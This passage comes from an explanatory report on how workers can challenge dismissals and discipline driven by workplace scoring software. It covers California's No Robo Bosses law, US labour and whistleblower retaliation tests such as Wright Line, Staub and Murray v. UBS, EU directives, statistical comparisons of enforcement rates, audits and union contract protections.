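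Workers in private companies face the same practical problem. A warehouse worker can add up scanner gaps by hand, but Foodinho's excellence score was harder to check because it depended on the best and worst riders in the city. Correcting one of those riders' data could change everyone else's score. An appeal against such a score needs the whole group's data, or a reviewer with access to it. The employer must also keep the version of the model it used, since a newer one may produce a different score.

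### American state rules

California has gone furthest among US states. Its first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

Newsom signed a second version, the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, so no worker could use it in December 2026. Its union sponsor said that signing it would make California the first state to require human oversight of such decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, including in discipline and discharge, but its law does not require a person to make the decision.

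Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) summarises employers' main duties under the Act. An employer may not rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the result with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the data, and the name of someone who can explain the decision. Workers can also ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article on the website of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill.

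Requiring corroboration is a stronger test than requiring a signature, because the reviewer has to find evidence besides the score. It is less useful if the personnel file consists of warnings produced by the same software. Employers and workers will also dispute the word "primarily". An employer can avoid sending the notice by saying that the score was one factor among several, and without the notice the worker will have trouble proving otherwise. A contact who can explain a decision also may not have the power to reverse it.

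Employers object to the cost and the legal risk. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) complains that the law regulates "low-risk applications" and adds compliance burdens. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that Newsom thought the 2025 bill duplicated existing rules. These objections have some merit. A small farm that uses a scheduling app has no compliance department, and a definition of automated systems broad enough to cover a disguised scoring tool will also cover some harmless ones.

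Reviewing automated disciplinary decisions looks affordable. Suppose each review takes half an hour of a supervisor's time at $60 an hour. Amazon's Robbinsville warehouse issued more than 15,000 disciplinary actions in a year. If software had proposed every one, reviewing them all would have cost about $450,000, or a little over $100 for each of the warehouse's 4,200 workers. An employer could reduce this cost by issuing fewer warnings.

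The objection about delay is stronger where someone might get hurt, but both laws allow quick action. Seattle waives the notice period for egregious misconduct, and California's law lets a manager act as soon as other evidence supports the score. In less urgent disputes, a two-week wait does the employer little harm, while a driver who waits 111 days for reinstatement may have lost nearly a third of a year's income.

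## How can retaliation behind a score be proved or prevented?

An appeal can correct a wrong score, but it does little for a worker whose score is accurate and whose manager used it selectively. The warehouse worker who circulated a petition about the heat, described earlier, did have 35 minutes off task. Her retaliation case depends on why her manager warned her but excused a colleague with the same record. Laws differ in how much of this she has to prove and how much her employer has to disprove.

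### The American labour-law test

The US labour board uses a test called *Wright Line*, after a 1980 board decision, to decide whether an employer penalised a worker for union activity or other joint efforts by employees to improve their conditions. The board's general counsel, who prosecutes these cases, must prove that the worker took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility towards such activity was a motive for the penalty. The employer can still win by showing that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway.

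Employers seldom admit hostility, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as a warning two days after a petition, an unusually harsh penalty, or a reason that changes between the letter and the hearing. The NLRB confirmed in *Intertape Polymer Corp* (2023) that indirect evidence can be enough. According to its summary of the ruling, *Board Clarifies 2019 Decision on 'Wright Line' Burden*, the hostility need not concern the particular worker, so a manager's angry remarks about union supporters in general can support a worker's case even if the manager never mentioned that worker.

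An employer's knowledge may be easier to prove if it has scored people for union support. Frerick and colleagues describe how IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers oppose unions, scored hospital employees in 2021 on how likely they were to organise or vote for a union. A hospital that held such a list would struggle to claim it did not know who the supporters were. But a prediction does not prove that a person did anything, or that the manager who dismissed them had read it.

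A recorded breach mainly helps the employer with its defence. In the petition case, the scanner log shows a breach of the written rule, and it is dated and was not written by anyone hostile to the petition. The worker's best reply is that a colleague with the same 35 minutes received no warning, which shows that the employer does not always apply its rule. If she cannot get his record, the employer's defence may look complete.

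*Wrong Line*, a law journal article, proposes changing the test so that workers have less to prove at the start and get a formal chance to rebut the employer's defence. The petitioner could use that chance to introduce her colleague's record, though she would still have to obtain it. Neither the current test nor the proposed one would help most American gig workers, because the federal labour law excludes independent contractors.

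### A dismissal by someone who knew nothing

The knowledge requirement can defeat a case even when a manager has clearly retaliated. In July 2026 the labour board decided the case of Daequan Smith, who had worked at an Amazon delivery station next to the Staten Island warehouse. According to NLRB's *Amazon.com Services Inc* (2026), an area manager asked Smith in autumn 2021 whether he was "with the Union" and, when he said yes, replied, "I'm a union buster."

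The manager later sent Smith home before the end of a shift. The next day, the assignment screen showed an easier job for Smith and a harder one for a colleague, and the manager logged in and swapped them. He then stood and watched Smith work. An administrative judge found that sending Smith home early, changing the assignments and supervising Smith more closely were all unlawful retaliation, and Amazon did not contest those findings before the board.

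Smith lost his job on 3 November 2021 for a different reason: his balance of unpaid time had fallen below zero. Amazon gives employees this time for unplanned absences, and its software deducts hours by comparing their schedules with their clock records. On 24 October the company had moved decisions about such cases from the site to a human resources centre in Arizona. On 27 October the centre emailed Smith and gave him 48 hours to explain. He checked his personal email once or twice a week and did not reply in time. Two days later the software generated a list that included his name, and a coordinator who had never met him decided to dismiss him.

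The coordinator testified that he had spoken to nobody at the site and did not know about Smith's union activity. The judge believed him, so the case failed at the second step of *Wright Line* and Amazon never had to show that it would have dismissed Smith anyway. The result depended heavily on who made the decision. The judge accepted that Amazon might not have disproved that managers at the site knew about the activity, and before the change those managers had sometimes given people with negative balances a final warning instead of dismissing them.

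The ruling is sound if the time records were accurate, because a worker who runs out of leave cannot keep a job merely by supporting a union. But it gives employers a reason to let distant staff act on lists, whether or not anyone has checked how a local manager influenced the data. The Arizona coordinator said he had decided on more than 1,000 dismissals in this way since October 2021. Smith won pay for the time he lost when the manager sent him home, at least half an hour, plus interest and compensation for any other foreseeable losses. The board ruled four years and eight months after his dismissal.

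### When a biased manager feeds the record

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other reported that he had broken its terms. A senior human resources manager looked at his file and dismissed him. Applying what lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory, the court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the person punished, and thereby causes the punishment.

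The same reasoning would apply to a supervisor who enters false idle time, knowing that software will add it up and that someone in another state will act on the total. Smith's union argued that the area manager had tampered with Smith's time records. The records showed extra clock entries on one day in October, but Smith had also had trouble with his badge and phone, and the board found no proof of tampering. It therefore did not decide whether the *Staub* theory applies in labour cases.

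*Staub* also requires a person with a bad motive. If an accountant's risk score rises because she copied invoices for a fraud report, no supervisor has tried to get her punished, so the theory doesn't help her.

### Lighter burdens for whistleblowers

Some whistleblower laws do not require proof that the employer intended to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of fraud at publicly traded companies. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, said that UBS dismissed him after he reported pressure to slant his research in favour of the bank's traders. UBS said it was cutting costs. The court held unanimously that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent. He had to show only that his report was a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. UBS then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence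 that it would have dismissed him anyway. In February 2025 an appeals court set aside Murray's jury verdict for a second time, because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

The accountant could use this test to argue that her report contributed to her dismissal, because the copying she did for it raised her score. Her employer might answer that it acted on the copying, not the report, and courts do not always treat taking documents as part of a protected report.

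The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 shifts the burden of proof further onto the employer. Under Article 21, a person must show that they made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. This is easier for the worker than the Platform Work Directive's rule on dismissal, which first requires facts that suggest retaliation. But the Whistleblower Directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety and data protection, so it may not cover a complaint about a hot warehouse.

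| Law | What the worker's side must show | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| *Wright Line* (US union and group activity) | Protected activity, the employer's knowledge and a hostile motive | It would probably have done the same anyway |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US financial whistleblowers) | A report the employer knew of, which contributed to the treatment | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
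| EU Whistleblower Directive | A protected report and a detriment | Duly justified grounds |

An employer can still rely on a recorded breach under all three laws. Under the EU rule, for example, it can cite the 35 minutes as its justified ground, and the outcome then depends on how it treated other people with 35 minutes.

### The proposal to presume intrusive monitoring unlawful

In 2022 Abruzzo, the labour board's general counsel, proposed a framework under which some cases would not require proof of an employer's motive, or proof that it had punished anyone. The board would look at the employer's monitoring and management practices as a whole, and would presume that the employer had broken the law if those practices would tend to stop a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity.

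The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate need that it could not meet in a less harmful way. The board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights. Even if the need outweighed those rights, the employer would have to tell employees which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

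Abruzzo argues for the presumption on the grounds that workers have to talk to each other, usually at work, before they can organise, and that they have a right to keep their union activity confidential. Constant monitoring and a punishing pace of work can prevent those first conversations, leaving no activity for an employer to retaliate against and so no case under *Wright Line*. Current law handles this problem badly. Frerick and colleagues explain that the board generally objects to surveillance only if it is out of the ordinary, so an employer that installs intrusive software before any campaign begins is safer than one that waits.

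Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, objected to the proposal's breadth. Its *NLRB General Counsel Announces Plans to Crack Down on Workplace Monitoring Practices* (2022) argued that the proposal would cover security cameras, entry badges and dashboard cameras, regardless of the employer's intent or whether a union was present. The firm called the test "virtually impossible for employers to pass" because an employer that proved its need and had no milder alternative could still lose when the board weighed the interests.

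The objection about predictability is a good one, because a haulage company that installs cameras to prevent crashes should be able to find out beforehand whether they are lawful, and a test based on all its practices together makes that difficult. The objection about intent is weaker. An employer can suppress organising without meaning to, and the proposal left room for a company to defend cameras that prevent crashes. A list of practices that trigger the presumption, such as recording employees' conversations during breaks, would have resolved much of the criticism.

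The board never adopted the framework. Acting general counsel Cowen withdrew the memo and more than two dozen others on 14 February 2025, in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (Cowen, 2025). He cited the agency's backlog rather than any fault in the proposal, writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing".

Advocates have since revived the idea. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a summary of Frerick and colleagues' report, calls on the board to declare the more intrusive forms of electronic surveillance presumptively illegal. It also calls on the board to treat algorithmic management as an unfair labour practice in itself. This second proposal would cover harmless scheduling software and is harder to defend.

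The board is unlikely to agree soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) reports that the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has cut the number of open cases by more than half, so the backlog is a weaker reason than it was. But in August 2026 she listed *Stericycle* among the decisions she wants the board to overturn. Under that ruling, the board presumes a neutral work rule unlawful if it tends to deter an economically dependent employee from protected activity, reasoning close to that of the 2022 proposal. The board has traditionally required three votes to reverse a precedent, and according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, Republicans will hold a 3–1 majority until at least December 2027.

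### Comparing enforcement rates

Where the law does not presume retaliation, the most persuasive evidence is often how the employer treated other workers. In a hypothetical warehouse, managers may discipline anyone who spends more than 30 minutes off task in a day. Over a year, 200 workers exceed that limit, ten of whom had earlier complained about safety.

| | Over the threshold | Disciplined | Share |
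|---|---|---|---|
| Had complained | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Had not complained | 190 | 57 | 30% |

Managers disciplined 66 of the 200 workers, so if complaining made no difference, we would expect about three of the ten complainers to be among them. If managers had picked the 66 at random, the chance of including at least nine of the ten would be about 1 in 4,300, so luck is a poor explanation. But this figure is not the probability that the employer is innocent, because managers do not pick at random and may have had other reasons for disciplining the complainers.

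The complainers may simply have had more time off task. Suppose the records, split by minutes, look like this:

| Time off task | Complainers disciplined | Others disciplined |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | None in this group | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| An hour or more | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the gap disappears because managers disciplined 90% of everyone with an hour or more. If all ten complainers had been in the lower group, the comparison would be 90% against 9%, and the case for retaliation would be much stronger.

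The table that seems to clear the employer could still mislead. A manager can cause the extra minutes by sending workers who complain to the part of the building where scanners fail, much as Smith's manager moved him to harder work. Comparing only people with similar minutes would then hide the retaliation, because the extra minutes were part of it. An investigator should therefore also compare each person's minutes before and after the complaint.

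Other explanations need checking too. The ten may have had earlier warnings, which would make a further penalty more likely. They may all work for one supervisor who disciplines nearly everyone. Or some may have complained only after they learned a warning was coming, in which case their complaints cannot have caused the warning.

If none of these explains the gap, about six of the nine penalties probably would not have happened without the complaints, because ordinary enforcement would have produced three. The figures can't identify which six, so each worker still has to bring her own case. But the 30% rate undermines the employer's claim that it would have disciplined her anyway, because it means that a rule and a recorded breach did not usually lead to a penalty for similar workers. An employer that disciplined 60% of similar workers would be in a better position under *Wright Line*, which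 requires only a probability, but could still fall short of the clear and convincing evidence required under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

### Which records would help

To tell these explanations apart, a worker or investigator needs more than the final score.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score history | Whether the score rose before or after the complaint |
| Dated changes to thresholds and watchlists | Whether someone made the rule stricter for the complainer or her team |
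| Overrides, with reasons | Which excuses managers accepted from other people |
| Log of who opened the file, and when | Whether a manager was looking for a breach before the software flagged one |
| Work assignments | Whether the complainer got harder tasks or worse equipment |

The viewing log may also help to prove that the person who signed the dismissal knew about the complaint. If that person had opened the complaint file that morning, the employer cannot easily claim that he or she was unaware of it. In a case like Smith's, a log of edits to the time records would have been better evidence of whether anyone tampered with them than either side's testimony.

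American workers often cannot get these records. Federal law does not require employers to disclose their monitoring, as Frerick and colleagues point out, so a worker may not know what to ask for. Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* adds that when software makes the decision, trade secret law often shields the proof of harm. Override records and viewing logs reveal little about how a model works, so an employer has a weak claim to keep them secret. A court could also let an independent expert examine a confidential model without giving the worker a copy.

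Seattle law applies a presumption against platforms that withhold their records. Legislators could extend it to employers that withhold score histories in retaliation cases, which would give employers a reason to preserve them. The presumption would be harsh on a small firm that deleted old logs under a routine schedule, but the law could apply it only to records that existed when the worker complained.

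### Preventing retaliation before it happens

The simplest precaution is to give the scoring software no access to the reporting hotline, the union membership list or grievance files. The manager who decides on a warning should also not know who has used the hotline, joined the union or filed a grievance, so that a hostile manager cannot pick targets from a list. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires employers to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential from everyone except authorised staff, unless the whistleblower agrees to disclosure.

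Separation does not stop a score from picking up behaviour that accompanies a complaint. In the earlier example of a company with 50,000 workers, the score wrongly flagged 25 people who had reported concerns, even though it did not use their reports. Separation can also make retaliation harder to prove, as in Smith's case, because the employer can argue that the decision-maker did not know about the complaint. Separation therefore works best when combined with a check of the data before anyone acts on the score.

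An independent reviewer could make that check whenever the software flags someone with an open report. The reviewer would need to know about the report and would ask whether the flagged activity was part of making it, whether the score rose afterwards, and how the company treated other people with the same score. Abruzzo's memo also mentions a proposal to let employees respond before the employer disciplines them based on monitoring data. This is especially useful here because the accountant may be the only person who can explain that she copied the invoices for a regulator.

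At four hours a case, reviewing the 25 flagged reporters would take 100 hours, which is trivial for a company of that size. But if the independent reviewer saw only reporters, a manager who learned that an employee's case had gone there would know that the employee had complained. The company could mix in 75 other flagged employees, chosen at random, so that only a quarter of the cases involved a report. Or it could review all of the roughly 560 people the software flags. That would take about 2,240 hours, a little more than one person's working year, and would also protect innocent people who had never complained.

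The reviewer needs some independence from the managers under suspicion, which a security department employee lacks if the report is about their boss. A large company could use its audit committee or an outside lawyer, though a lawyer who gets most of their income from the company may hesitate to disagree with it.

An independent audit that compares workers who have complained with those who have not can catch patterns that reviewers of single cases miss. The auditor would compare both flags and penalties, and give the company only the totals. The comparison should include workers below the score's threshold, because a score that pushes complainers over it may look fair if the auditor examines only those who crossed.

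Small numbers limit what an audit can find. Suppose that, among workers over the threshold, managers discipline 30% of those who haven't complained and 50% of those who have. If there are only ten complainers, and the auditor flags a problem when managers have disciplined at least six of them, the audit will miss this difference about 62% of the time. With 100 complainers, a similar test would catch it about 99% of the time. Small employers would have to combine several years of data or use an industry-wide auditor, and a clean result at a single site is only weak evidence that managers aren't retaliating.

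### Guilty complainers and urgent threats

Employers may worry, probably rightly, that some thieves who sense an investigation will file a report to gain protection. An independent review only delays a dismissal, and a company can limit the delay to, for example, five working days, so that a false report gains the thief a week's pay at most. A dated score history shows whether the suspicion came before the report. The EU's directive protects only people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and it requires penalties for knowingly false reports.

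The worry is more justified where the employer's burden of proof is high. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who made a genuine report but probably also stole may win if the employer's evidence of the theft is not clear and convincing. Congress accepted this drawback to protect people who would otherwise lose because the employer holds most of the evidence.

An employer can block a suspicious transfer at once and review the case before it suspends or disciplines anybody, which answers security teams' objection that they cannot wait for a reviewer while data is leaving the building. The block should not stop the employee from contacting a regulator, a lawyer or a union. The employer should also preserve the files, since they may be evidence of a theft, of the wrongdoing the employee reported, or of both.

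If someone is about to destroy a hospital's records, a complete lockout is justified whether or not they have an open report, and the reviewer can look at the case that afternoon. A company that regularly calls its cases emergencies should have to show afterwards how many of them were real emergencies.

### What unions have negotiated

Workers can also limit scores by contract. American employers with unionised staff must already bargain over introducing tracking technology and how they use the data, according to Abruzzo's account of board rulings.

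The best figures on the results come from Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members for him in January and February 2025, and asked whether their contract contained any of six protections on electronic monitoring or automated tracking. Thirty-eight percent reported at least one, while 42% did not know. The most common was advance notice of new tools, which 23% reported, and 12% said they had a right to correct the data.

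The most useful protection for a worker facing discipline is a right to dispute decisions based on the data. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's appendix to *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 17% of the 985 members who remembered their union's last negotiation reported having this right. Coverage of any kind ranged from 17% of members in AFSCME, which represents public employees, to 55% in SEIU, which represents service workers.

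These are members' beliefs about their contracts, and nobody checked them against the documents. Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported protections more often (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), although monitoring has attracted much more attention since 2021. This suggests that some of the beliefs are wrong or that the pattern is complicated.

Members who reported a protection felt they understood the tracking tools better, by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for their demographics, industry and union. They also felt they had more say over technology, by 0.75 points. He does not claim that the contracts caused these differences. People interested in technology may be more likely to know what their contract contains. The survey had no question about whether anyone had avoided an unfair penalty, so it cannot show whether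 these protections prevent retaliation.

Workers at Deutsche Telekom in Germany have gone further, according to an article on the news site Portside. They have won a ban on dismissal by algorithm without human involvement, and another on using digital monitoring data to discipline or dismiss individuals. If the employer keeps to it, the second ban removes the temptation to search a complainer's records for a breach. But managers who cannot use the data may rely more on their impressions, which are harder to check. A contract could reduce that risk by allowing monitoring data to be used in cases of serious misconduct, provided the union sees how the employer treated comparable cases.

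Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need to bargain over a system's design, because being told about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Bargaining would let a union insist that threshold changes be dated or that strike days be left out of a score, whereas an employer can consult staff and then ignore them. The OECD experiment in three German firms, mentioned earlier, gives employers some reason not to fear that bargaining would make the software less useful. But it concerned consultation, not bargaining, and its results on productivity and job quality don't show whether workers who complained were any safer from retaliation.
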